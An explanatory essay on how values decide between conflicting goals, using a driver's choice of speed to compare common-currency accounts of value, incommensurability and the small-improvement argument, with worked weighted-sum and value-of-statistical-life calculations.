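# How values decide between conflicting goals

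## What it means for a value to decide between goals

People, animals and some machines pursue several goals at once. These goals often conflict, and an agent that cannot achieve them all gives up some of one for another. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers commonly explain this choice by what the agent values, but they disagree about what form these values take and how they affect the choice.

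A driver is taking a passenger on a 20 km trip, which takes 20 minutes at 60 km/h and 15 minutes at 80 km/h. In this example, the risk of death on the trip is 1 in 10 million at the lower speed and 3 in 10 million at the higher one (both figures are invented). Driving faster therefore saves five minutes and adds 2 in 10 million to the risk. Both amounts are small for a single trip, but over ten million such trips, the higher speed would save 50 million minutes, or about 95 years of travel time, and cause two more deaths.

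The driver leaves at 8.43 for an appointment at nine. At 60 km/h she would arrive at 9.03, and at 80 km/h she would arrive at 8.58. She wants to be on time and her passenger to arrive unhurt, but neither speed is better for both goals.

### Values, goals and means

A value, such as safety or punctuality, is something an agent treats as worth having or respecting across many situations. A goal is a particular outcome the agent sets out to bring about, such as arriving by nine. The driver may have valued punctuality all her adult life, but she has had this goal only since she made the appointment, and at nine she will have met it or missed it. Goals can also conflict one day and not the next while the values behind them stay the same. If she had left at 8.35, she would have arrived at 8.55 at the lower speed, and none of her goals would have required the higher speed.

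A means is whatever the agent does for the sake of a goal. Haas gives the example of making coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not worthwhile in itself, but it is worth doing because it leads to drinking the coffee, which may be. Driving at 80 km/h is a means in the same way.

The instrumental principle holds that a rational agent takes the means necessary to its goals. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes a widely discussed reading on which the principle demands only coherence, so the agent must either take the means or give up the goal. A driver is incoherent if she intends to arrive by nine, knows she must go faster to do so, and stays at 60 km/h. She can resolve this either by accelerating or by accepting that she will be late, and on this reading the principle gives her no reason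 to prefer either option. Something else has to determine which goal she gives up, and values are the usual candidate.

So although a speed is only a means, in choosing one she is in effect choosing between goals, because a speed that serves one goal better serves the other less well. At 80 km/h she is still pursuing safety, but accepts a little less of it.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

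"Why did she drive at 80?" can be a request for an explanation or for a justification, and the two requests can have very different answers. Wallace and Kiesewetter contrast asking why something happened, or what will happen next, with an agent's asking what she ought to do.

Suppose the driver thinks her appointment is at nine, but it is really at ten. Nothing then favours hurrying. The supposed fact that it starts at nine still motivates her, and the fact that she believes this can explain why she hurries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes between reasons that favour an action, those that motivate it and those that explain it, and illustrates the difference with Othello. No reason favours his killing Desdemona, who has been faithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains why he kills her. The entry also distinguishes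 goals from motivating reasons. The driver's goal is to arrive by nine, and her motivating reason is the supposed fact that the appointment starts then.

Agents also act against their own judgment. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it is time to go back to a conference paper. Similarly, the driver may be convinced that 60 km/h is right and still drive at 80. A correct theory of what she ought to do could therefore predict the wrong speed, and predicting every driver's speed exactly would not show whether drivers go too fast.

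How values decide between goals is a question about what explains an agent's choices. Much of the related philosophical work is about what agents ought to do. It bears on the explanatory question mainly because agents deliberate. If the driver asks herself what she ought to do, her answer may be part of what moves her foot. An account of good reasoning can therefore also serve as a hypothesis about how people in fact choose, but it then needs evidence like any other hypothesis about behaviour.

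Some explanations that appeal to values are empty. Economists sometimes infer people's preferences solely from what they do, and Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that virtually any choice can then be described as an attempt to get the most of what the agent prefers. If "she values saving five minutes more than avoiding a 2 in 10 million risk" only restates that she drove at 80 km/h, it doesn't explain why she did. A real explanation has to identify something in the driver that existed before the choice and would have led her to drive at another speed had it been different.

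### What can represent a value

A representation of value is whatever in the agent carries information about what matters and can affect its choices. It need not be conscious or take the form of words. Haas contrasts two kinds of economics. Neoclassical economists mostly treat value as a theoretical construct, and describe people as if they maximised some inner quantity. Only neuroeconomists, who study economic choice through the brain, make a claim about a representation, because they hold that the brain actually assigns values to the alternatives.

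The most familiar form is a number assigned to each option. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, compares a cardinal scale of value to a thermometer or a yardstick, because it gives the size of the difference between two items in a common unit. An agent that has such numbers for minutes and for risk can decide a new case, such as a trip on which the higher speed saves ten minutes instead of five.

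A ranking contains less information because it places 60 km/h above 80 km/h without showing by how much. It therefore can't be used to work out how much more time the faster trip would have to save to change the order.

A rule may involve no comparison. For example, "Never above 60 with a passenger in the car" sets the same speed limit whether driving faster would save five minutes or fifty.

The fourth and least obvious form is a way of dividing up the options. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha explicitly rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still holds some of her old values in the way she divides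 up her choices. Similarly, a driver who only ever asks "motorway or back road?" may never weigh one speed against another.

On an ordinary morning, all four kinds of driver might do 60 km/h, and an observer could not tell them apart. But if driving faster would save more time, a driver who works with numbers may speed up while one who follows the rule does not. Showing that an agent holds a value is also not enough to show that the value decided what she did. A driver with a passenger in the back and very little fuel has two reasons to choose the lower speed, but she may have chosen it only to save fuel.

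### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Two terms from value theory recur in the debate, and writers use them in conflicting ways. Chang's usage is the clearest, because she applies one term to values and the other to the things that have them.

Two values are incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. Chang's example is pleasure and fairness. If no such scale measures them, it can't be true that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure, or that the fairness of a progressive tax is three times as valuable as the pleasure of a slice of blueberry pie.

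Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. It is tempting to call them equal. But if they were exactly equal, then any small improvement to the legal career, however slight, would make it the better of the two, and that seems wrong. So they are not equal. Not everyone accepts the argument. Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and that we merely do not know which. Others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is vague, and has no definite application to such a pair. Chang herself holds that the options may stand in a fourth relation, which she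 calls being on a par, and she keeps the word "incomparable" for pairs that do not stand even in that one. (The encyclopedia entry, to add to the confusion, calls the two careers "incommensurable".)

Two goals can be ranked even if they share no common unit, and Chang warns against assuming otherwise. Suppose the higher speed added 1 in 100 to the risk of death, instead of the 2 in 10 million in the example. The driver could immediately put 60 km/h first, even if no scale measured both safety and punctuality. The options do have to be compared in some respect, which philosophers call the covering value. Chang notes that two careers may be incomparable with respect to well-being but comparable with respect to economic security.

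Neither term means conflict. Isaiah Berlin, as Chang recounts, called values "incommensurable" when they cannot both be fully realized, as with justice and mercy. Safety and punctuality conflict in Berlin's sense at 8.43 a.m., and would even if the driver could convert one into the other at a fixed rate.

Incomparable options are mainly a problem for theories of justification. Many philosophers believe that no one can rationally justify a choice between them, and some say the agent just picks one. Explaining the choice is a separate problem. The car will travel at some speed whether or not one speed is better, so anyone who thinks the driver's options are incomparable still has to explain why she drives at the speed she does.

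### Reinforcement learning in brief

Several accounts of choice borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn from the results of their own actions. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which is a description of its situation. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number that marks how good the result was. A *policy* determines which action the agent takes in which state, and the aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. To get there the agent keeps a *learned value* for each action in each state: an estimate of the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. In Q-learning, the method that Aronowitz uses as an introduction, the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

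$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a') - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

$s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that followed and $s'$ the next state. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks future reward, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the estimate for "drive at 80" when leaving home is 5. The driver does so, receives no reward yet, and is halfway and on schedule, where her best action has a learned value of 8. With a discount of 0.9, this result implies a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the first action, which is 2.2 more than the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.22, to 5.22. A common rule for choosing actions is to take the one with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally.

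In this vocabulary, a learned value is a forecast of reward, so even grinding coffee beans can have a high value. Reward represents what is worth having for its own sake. Because it is a single number, whoever sets it has already settled the driver's problem by fixing how many minutes make up for how much risk. Haas quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, for the hypothesis that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of reward. A machine's designer sets its reward, but animals have to generate their own, and Haas reports a lively dispute over how their brains turn a taste or an embrace into reward.

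### Five views of the driver's choice

On the simplest view, the agent represents the worth of every option on one common scale and takes the highest. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, finds this claim repeated across the behavioural, cognitive and neuroscientific literatures. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is any universal scale. They propose that people compare options only through particular covering values, which may reflect their goals, motives or state at the time. Values might also work as priorities and limits, so that the driver considers the clock only after the trip is safe enough. Other philosophers, whose position Wallace and Kiesewetter describe, think that most goals are vague, and that a person has to work out what loyalty to friends or success in a career requires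 of her before there is anything definite to weigh. On Aronowitz's account, values can also influence the choice earlier, by shaping the list of options from which the agent chooses.

The five views disagree about whether the driver has an exchange rate between minutes and risk, and about whether she already has it when she faces the choice or works it out by thinking. They also disagree about whether her values affect how she compares the two speeds or how she frames the question beforehand. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* tries to answer critics of the single scale, who argue that a number of pathways to action bypass value altogether. Their objection applies to all five views. If the critics are right, a driver can accurately represent the worth of her passenger's safety and still drive at 80 km/h out of habit.

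## The view that all values are weighed on one scale

On this view, safety and punctuality both contribute to one overall number for each speed, and the driver chooses the speed with the higher number. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* criticizes this assumption but acknowledges that models of decision-making typically make something like it. Chandra Sripada of the University of Michigan defends it in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026). His version is more flexible than the simple one that he thinks most critics target.

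### Why an order is not enough

Sripada defines a common currency of value as a single continuous dimension that represents how good or bad the agent expects each alternative to be overall, even when the alternatives are of very different kinds. The dimension must also represent the magnitude of the values or of the differences between them. An agent lacks a common currency if it knows only which option is better, follows fixed rules, or repeats whatever it has done most often.

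The driver needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. She ranks arriving on time above arriving late, and arriving late above a fatal crash, whether being late would mean having to apologize or losing her job. But the extra risk of driving at 80 km/h might be worth taking to keep her job and not worth taking to avoid an apology. To decide, she has to compare the difference in value between arriving on time and arriving late with the difference between arriving late and a fatal crash.

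The definition allows an agent to score each attribute of an option separately before combining the scores. It also allows a good to be worth less the more of it the agent already has, and some things, such as water in the body, to be best at one level and worse above or below it. The scale does not have to measure pleasure, because Sripada defines value by its role in selecting between options. He presents the view as an empirical claim that holds very widely, with possible exceptions, and accepts that it could turn out to be false.

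### The "How else?" argument

One argument for a common scale is that people trade food, money, safety, leisure and company against one another, and it is hard to see how else they could do so. Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument, and he thinks storing the trade-offs without a scale quickly becomes too complex.

An agent that stored the exchange rate between each pair of goods separately would need 45 rates for ten goods and 4,950 for 100. An agent that places every good on one scale needs only ten numbers, or 100, and can work out all the rates from those. The real difference is larger, because rates also vary with amounts. Someone who has just eaten, for example, will give up less for bread. A common scale also makes updating easier. If a food stops providing the benefit the agent expected, the agent has to change only that food's number, rather than its exchange rate with every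 other good. Similarly, a driver with a newborn in the back could give more weight to safety, and her speed, following distance and willingness to overtake would all change together.

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives the argument an evolutionary form. An animal's actions differ in how much energy, water and time they use, how much they expose it to predators, and what benefits they bring, such as food, rest, mates or a nesting site. These considerations can conflict, as when there is a predator near a watering hole. An animal that represents the expected worth of its actions can use its abilities efficiently in such conditions, so natural selection will tend to favour one that does. But Spurrett argues that if efficiency were all that mattered, organisms would represent expected worth comprehensively and consistently, and none of them do. Producing and using such representations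 takes resources. A creature might compare foods in fine detail and still switch between foraging and other activities without comparing them.

This reservation points to the weakness of the "How else?" argument, which shows only that a common scale would be a good solution, and is most convincing where trade-offs are numerous and keep changing. At 8.43 the driver faces one trade-off, of a kind she meets most mornings, and a simple rule might serve her just as well. Sripada also cites models of learning in which one estimate sums rewards of different kinds, and brain regions whose activity rises with the expected worth of many different goods. Other models he cites successfully predict choices between options such as cars that differ in cost, safety and style.

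### Weights and exchange rates

The simplest way to put several values on one scale is to score an option on each attribute, weight the scores and add them up:

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x_1) + w_2u_2(x_2) + \dots + w_nu_n(x_n), \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's level on attribute $i$, such as its travel time in minutes. The function $u_i$ turns this level into a score from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weight $w_i$ is the share of the total that depends on that attribute.

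Suppose the driver considers travel times from 10 to 30 minutes and risks of death from 0 to 10 in 10 million. Both scores fall in a straight line from 1 at best to 0 at worst, so each extra minute lowers the time score by 0.05, and each extra 1 in 10 million risk of death lowers the safety score by 0.1. Let safety have a weight of 0.6 and time 0.4.

| | 60 km/h | 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.90 | 0.70 |
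| Time score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74 | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.72 |

The slower trip wins narrowly. The exchange rate follows from the same numbers, because it is the loss in total value from one unit of risk divided by the loss from one minute:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.06}{0.02} = 3 \text{ minutes per 1 in 10 million}$$

So the driver would give up six minutes to avoid the extra risk of 2 in 10 million. Driving at 60 km/h takes only five minutes longer, so she stays at 60.

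A weight depends on the range of levels under consideration, so these weights don't mean that safety matters one and a half times as much to her as time does. If she considered travel times from 10 to 50 minutes instead, each minute would change the time score by only half as much. To keep the same exchange rate, she would need a weight of about 0.43 for safety and 0.57 for time. Time would then have the larger weight, but she would make the same choices, because only the exchange rate describes what she is willing to give up.

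Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describe how a confused decision maker can find such trade-offs by systematically probing his own feelings. (They call the objectives "incommensurable", but they cannot mean quite what Chang means, since their procedure, if it succeeds, produces a common scale.) One could ask the driver how long the 60 km/h trip would have to take before she found the two speeds equally good. If she answers 21 minutes, she treats six minutes as equal to 2 in 10 million, and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 follow. She may have reported an exchange rate that she already had, or made one up in response to the question. Either would help her to decide well, but only a rate that she already had could explain how she drove before she was asked.

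The scores need not fall in a straight line. Saving five minutes may matter much more to her if she arrives at 8.58 instead of 9.03 than if she arrives at 8.50 instead of 8.55. The formula can handle this with a time score that drops sharply at nine. Her exchange rate then varies with her arrival time, but she still adds the scores.

Adding up separate scores for each attribute goes wrong when the worth of one attribute depends on the level of another. Suppose the driver gives 100 to arriving unhurt and on time, 90 to arriving unhurt and late, and 0 to any trip with a fatal crash, because punctuality is worth nothing to her after a crash. She is offered two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives her either a safe, punctual trip or a late trip with a fatal crash. The second gives her either a safe, late trip or a punctual trip with a fatal crash. Both carry an even chance of being on time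 and an even chance of a crash, so adding a score for punctuality to a score for safety makes them equally good. But the driver prefers the first, because it averages 50 on her scale and the second averages 45.

She still has a single number for every outcome, so the fact that the points don't simply add up does not refute the common scale. She just needs a more complicated formula, in which the 10 points for punctuality count only if there is no crash. On an ordinary trip the correction is tiny, because even at the higher speed she would lose those points on only 3 trips out of 10 million.

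### A price for risk and a price for time

Governments face the driver's trade-off whenever they set a speed limit or rebuild a junction. Many use money as the common scale, which requires a price for a small change in the risk of death. The U.S. Department of Transportation defines the value of a statistical life as the extra cost that people would bear for reductions in risk that together lower the expected number of deaths by one. Suppose ten million travellers would each pay 1.30 dollars to remove a 1 in 10 million risk of death. Together they would pay 13 million dollars to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is 13 million dollars. The travellers have not priced any particular person's life, and they need not be willing to die for that sum.

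With this figure, the driver's extra risk of 2 in 10 million is valued at 2.60 dollars. If her time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the five minutes she saves are worth 1.67 dollars, so the slower trip is the better choice. The faster trip becomes better if her time is worth more than 31.20 dollars an hour. At 20 dollars an hour, it would have to save at least 7.8 minutes to make up for the risk.

Both prices in this calculation are assumptions, but they are close to the official American ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes, currently gives 14.2 million dollars per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from 9.1 million for 2012. The department's slides for grant applicants, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026),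 give both prices for 2024, at 13.7 million dollars per statistical life and 21.80 dollars per person-hour.

| | Assumed prices | Official prices, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | 13 million dollars | 13.7 million dollars |
| Cost of the extra risk | 2.60 dollars | 2.74 dollars |
| Value of an hour | 20 dollars | 21.80 dollars |
| Worth of five minutes | 1.67 dollars | 1.82 dollars |
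| Hourly value at which the choice flips | 31.20 dollars | 32.88 dollars |

Other authorities value time differently. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists 16.45 dollars an hour for car travel in 2021 prices. Adjusted for inflation, this is about 18.90 dollars in 2024 prices, still well below the federal figure. Such figures differ partly because the value of time depends on income. The federal department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the hourly value as a percentage of hourly income. Analysts also disagree about whether a saving of five minutes should be valued at a full twelfth of the hourly figure, since people can do little with so short a time.

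None of these official prices makes the faster trip better for the driver, but counting her passenger's time can. The sum so far includes only her own minutes, while the department values time per person. If the passenger's five minutes are worth as much as hers, the saving doubles to 3.33 dollars at the assumed prices, which is more than 2.60, so the faster trip is better. However, the sum also leaves out injuries and property damage, which the department counts among the costs of crashes and which would favor the slower trip. A common scale makes the comparison easy once somebody has decided what to include, but that decision can determine the result.

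The department's slides work through an example in which one project both saves time and prevents deaths. A road crosses a railway, where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by an average of two minutes and seven people have died in ten years. Separating the road from the track would cost 50 million dollars. At 1.52 people per car and 21.80 dollars per person per hour, the time saved is worth 403,155 dollars a year. Avoiding 0.7 deaths a year is worth 9.59 million. The analyst adds these two values into a single total. Over ten years, with later years counted for less, the benefits come to about 57 million dollars, nearly all from safety, and the cost comes to about 41 million.

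### Where the scale operates

A department with a spreadsheet clearly uses a common scale, but critics doubt that drivers do. Sripada replies that a common scale can operate where the critics have not looked for it.

An agent may use the scale while learning but not while deciding. Suppose a driver has taken the same road for years. After each trip, the minutes saved and any frightening moments at a junction added up to one overall reward, which made her slightly more or less likely to drive at that speed again. Now she drives at 60 km/h without comparing anything. Some learning algorithms store only such tendencies, and Sripada counts them as using a common currency because a single measure of reward shaped the tendencies. If five minutes suddenly matter more, a driver who weighs the options can speed up at once, while one who relies on learned tendencies may need many more trips before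 her speed changes.

An agent may also use the scale to compare mental systems instead of options. In Sripada's example, a system that plans ahead gives option A 12 units and option B 4, while another system, which has learned from practice, recommends B without giving it any units. The agent cannot weigh that recommendation against the 12 and the 4, but it can ask which system is better to follow, given how accurate, quick and effortful each has been. Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, who found that people planned ahead more when accuracy earned a larger reward, but only where planning made them more accurate. A rule such as "think harder when more is at stake" would not produce that pattern.

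He explains people's use of shortcuts in a similar way, saying they learn which shortcut works well for which sort of problem. But he concedes that someone using a shortcut doesn't choose between the options directly by their value. This is a considerable concession in the driver's case. If habit takes over because it is quick and has worked well, a common scale explains why she relied on habit, but it doesn't follow that she has any exchange rate between minutes and risk.

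Lastly, Sripada, like Haas, distinguishes a scale that the mind represents from the economists' mathematical summary of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number. One of their conditions is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If the best result is set at 1 and the worst at 0, the number for any other result is the chance of the best, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent would find exactly as good as that result. At the assumed prices, the driver would accept an extra risk of death of at most about 1.3 in 10 million to avoid being late. If arriving on time is 1 and dying is 0, arriving late is therefore about 0.99999987. This number summarises what she would accept, whether or not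 her mind represents it.

The distinction matters because people's preferences are often inconsistent. Sripada describes an employer choosing between two job candidates. A has the better personality and B has the better work ethic, and people choose each about half the time. Then a third candidate, S, applies, who closely resembles A. People now choose A much less often, while B's share hardly changes. This pattern violates the conditions of the economic theory, so no utility function can summarise it.

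A mechanism in the mind could still produce this pattern of choices. Sripada uses multi-attribute decision field theory, a model in which attention moves at random between the attributes. While the employer thinks about work ethic, B gains on both other candidates. While she thinks about personality, A and S both gain on B, and which of the two gains more varies randomly. The gains accumulate until one candidate reaches a threshold. B is therefore still chosen about half the time, and A and S share the rest.

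This is a good answer to the charge that inconsistent choices refute every kind of common scale. But on Sripada's account, how people trade one attribute against another can depend on what else is on offer and on where their attention happens to go. The calculation in dollars assumes a fixed exchange rate between minutes and risk, and the driver might have a single scale of value in her head without having such a rate.

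### What would show a weight to be wrong

If the driver drives at 80 km/h, someone who counts only the driver's own time can conclude that she values it at more than 31.20 dollars an hour. With no other evidence, this figure is just another way of describing her choice. It begins to explain something when it also has to fit choices that were not used to calculate it.

She accepted a risk of 2 in 10 million to save five minutes when she drove at 80, so she requires a saving of at most 2.5 minutes for each 1 in 10 million of risk. Suppose that on another morning, when being on time matters just as much, a faster route would save ten minutes and add 3 in 10 million to the risk. That saves more than three minutes for each 1 in 10 million, so she should take it. If she refuses, no constant exchange rate fits both choices.

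A stricter test adds a third good. Suppose she will pay up to 20 dollars to save an hour, and up to 1.30 dollars to avoid a risk of 1 in 10 million. If money, time and safety share one scale, she must also be willing to spend up to 3.9 minutes to avoid that risk. If she will spend only one minute, no set of weights fits all three choices. With ten goods, nine exchange rates fix the other 36. This simplicity makes a common scale attractive in the "How else?" argument, but it also makes the view easier to refute, because there are 36 predictions to check.

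A defender of this view can explain away a failed test by saying that the driver refused the faster route because it was ugly, or because her weights had changed overnight. Either explanation could be true, but explanations like these could also excuse every failure. To prevent that, before seeing the choices, the investigator has to list the attributes and say when their weights may change.

The U.S. Department of Transportation publishes its weights in advance, so readers can easily check its decisions against them. In its *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2022), the department lets applicants use local data for many purposes but asks them to use its own values for deaths, injuries and travel time. In the freight and highway programme described in the 2026 slides, it may select a large project only if it finds the project cost-effective. A safety project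 that now fails this test could therefore pass if the department raised its value for a statistical life. If the department regularly funded projects with poor benefit-cost results and rejected similar ones with good results, its published weights would not explain its decisions.

Drivers don't publish anything like this. Even if a driver passed every test of consistency, that would show only that she chooses as if she had a common scale. Sripada's claim is about mechanisms, so it also needs evidence from inside the agent, such as brain recordings. He accepts that strong evidence that people choose by fixed rules or bare rankings in some domain would refute his view there. He also calls the current evidence on how people select between mental systems and shortcuts "certainly not decisive".

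## The view that some values share no scale

When no fixed exchange rate fits a driver's choices, a defender of the common scale can say that the driver's weights changed from one morning to the next. The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown would doubt that the driver ever had a single set of weights. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, they argue that people compare options only with respect to particular values, and that no universal scale converts one such comparison into another. Their theory covers everyday choices between things like cameras, apartments and jobs but not gambles, so applying it to a small risk of death extends it a little.

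### Covering values

A university has to appoint an assistant professor. Candidate A has an h-index of 62, which means 62 of A's papers have at least 62 citations each, and students rate A's teaching at 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. A is the better researcher and B is the better teacher, and the university says both research and teaching should count.

On the common-scale view, the selectors need an exchange rate between research and teaching. A's 22-point lead in h-index would cancel B's 3-point lead in teaching if each teaching point were worth about 7.3 points of h-index. Walasek and Brown hold that no such rate exists, because research and teaching do not both contribute to some further quantity such as "academic quality". Selectors who consider only these two candidates have to pick one of the two values and appoint whoever does better on it.

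Whichever value they pick becomes their covering value, which works as a common currency only in its own context. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation in extraversion improves a person's teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate who leads by one standard deviation in extraversion can then trail by up to 1.75 in conscientiousness and still teach at least as well. Conscientiousness may matter more for research, so the selectors need a separate set of weights for each covering value, whereas most models of choice have only one set. Similarly, the driver can make up for a little extra speed, but not for being late, by leaving a longer gap to the car in front, because speed and the gap both affect the risk of a crash.

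Many choices are still easy on this theory, because only one covering value matters at the time. A person chooses a sorbet over a bag of fries when thirsty and the fries when hungry, and we can explain the switch without a scale that compares hunger and thirst. Similarly, a driver might do 80 km/h alone on Monday and 60 km/h with a passenger on Tuesday because punctuality mattered on one day and safety on the other. Choices are hard when two covering values matter at once, as they do at 8.43. The agent can then decide by one of them, or count how many values favour each option, which with two values gives a tie.

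Walasek and Brown admit that it is difficult to prove that a common scale does not exist. They argue instead that several puzzling findings become less puzzling if there isn't one. For example, the amount people will pay to relieve pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. When researchers asked people to choose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, and allowed them to answer "cannot compare", people gave that answer almost 20 per cent of the time. Without that option, they would have called the apartments equally good.

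Neither finding is strong evidence. People with more money would also pay more for relief if they used a common scale on which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. People who say they cannot compare two apartments may only mean that they find it difficult. The theory's best support comes from choices that reverse when the list of options changes, which a later section covers. Walasek and Brown argue that a common scale requires fixed trade-offs and so can't easily produce such reversals. That is true of the simple weighted sum, but Sripada's version of the scale allows trade-offs to shift with attention.

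Chang points out that denying a single unit for all values is much weaker than claiming that no two values share one. Minutes and risk might have an exchange rate even if no unit measured friendship, beauty and everything else. To show that the driver has no such rate, one has to show that safety and punctuality in particular share no scale.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some trade-offs are too easy for values to be incommensurable. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection will accept without hesitation a treatment that raises her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that people can make such choices systematically without a common scale, for instance by ignoring any risk below a certain size. This reply works for a single easy case. It would work less well if the woman's answers changed smoothly with the two risks, so that a slightly worse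 infection made her accept a slightly higher risk of miscarriage. A rule with one cut-off would not produce that pattern.

The theory's greatest weakness as an explanation is that it doesn't say what selects the covering value. Goals, bodily states and the wording of a question may all select it. If an observer infers from the driver's speed that punctuality was her covering value, the inference adds nothing to the observation. One of Walasek and Brown's thought experiments suggests a better procedure, in which an experimenter tells people choosing between two smartphones that battery life should matter most, then checks whether adding a third phone still changes their preference between the first two. Walasek and Brown expect that it wouldn't, which is a real prediction because the experimenter knows the covering value before anyone chooses.

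### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers reached the idea in a different way. On Raz's account, the reasons for and against an action are incommensurable if neither side weighs at least as much as the other. This definition excludes cases where the two sides weigh the same, as well as cases where one outweighs the other.

Raz supports this view partly by pointing to comparisons that people refuse to make. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The offer is insulting, and Raz thinks that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. Chang replies that people who would not sell a friendship might gladly give up money to have one. This suggests that they rank friendship far above money, which they could not do if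 the two were incomparable.

The small-improvement argument, which Raz's lawyer and clarinettist illustrate, does not depend on anything sacred. Suppose the driver knows that the faster trip takes 15 minutes and the slower one 20, knows both risks, and still judges that neither trip is better. Then a traffic light turns green and takes ten seconds off the slower trip. The argument runs as follows:

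1. The slower trip is neither better nor worse than the faster one.
2. The slower trip with ten seconds off is better than the slower trip was before.
3. The slower trip with ten seconds off is still not better than the faster one.
4. So the two original trips were not equally good. If they had been, anything better than the slower trip would also have been better than the faster one, which contradicts step 3.

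If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two options can compare, the trips are incomparable.

The philosopher John Broome pictures such cases by keeping one option fixed while the other improves in small steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for Raz's two careers. Here, the faster trip stays at 15 minutes while the slower one varies. The slower trip is clearly better if it takes 16 minutes and clearly worse if it takes an hour. With the weights from the previous section, the two are exactly equal only when the slower trip takes 21 minutes. If the small-improvement argument is right, there is instead a range, perhaps from 18 to 26 minutes, in which neither trip is better. Shortening the slower trip by ten seconds usually leaves it within that range.

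The argument was originally about preferences. According to the encyclopedia, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later wrote with Keeney about how to find one's trade-offs. In that form, it implies that a small bonus should not decide the choice for someone torn between two options, though it should for someone who finds them exactly equal. But this behaviour would not settle whether the values share a scale, because if the driver's brain had a single scale whose readings varied slightly from moment to moment, ten seconds would often fail to decide her choice too.

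### Ignorance and vagueness

One reply is that the driver doesn't know which trip is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with the example of a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the original tea, but not than the coffee. She doesn't seem to be ignorant of anything, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the first drink may fade before the second is finished, so she replaces the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

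This answer is weaker for careers, because no one has that kind of authority over which career would be better. For those cases, Chang describes an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length and concluded that neither shows more talent. She argues that the members have positive evidence that neither is better, and that anyone who says they are mistaken must explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly. The driver falls somewhere between the two examples, because she has authority over how much she minds being late but could be wrong about how bad being late would turn out to be.

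Vagueness is a more serious rival. Broome thinks that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. On his view, it is neither true nor false that the slower trip is better anywhere in the zone from 18 to 26 minutes, whereas Raz holds that it is false. Broome's own argument rests on a principle about comparatives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers have found counterexamples to it. But others defend the vagueness view as simpler, since everyone already accepts that words are vague, and if vagueness explains these cases, no further phenomenon is needed.

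Chang grants that the small-improvement argument does not by itself rule out vagueness. She argues against vagueness separately, by considering what happens when someone settles a borderline case by decree. If people agree to call everyone with fewer than a thousand hairs bald, nothing of substance remains to discuss about whether a man with 900 is bald. But if a committee decrees that one of two very different philosophers is "more talented", how they really compare seems as open as before. This is plausible for talent but less clearly so for the two trips, where the driver might decide that 22 minutes is her limit and feel that she has settled the matter.

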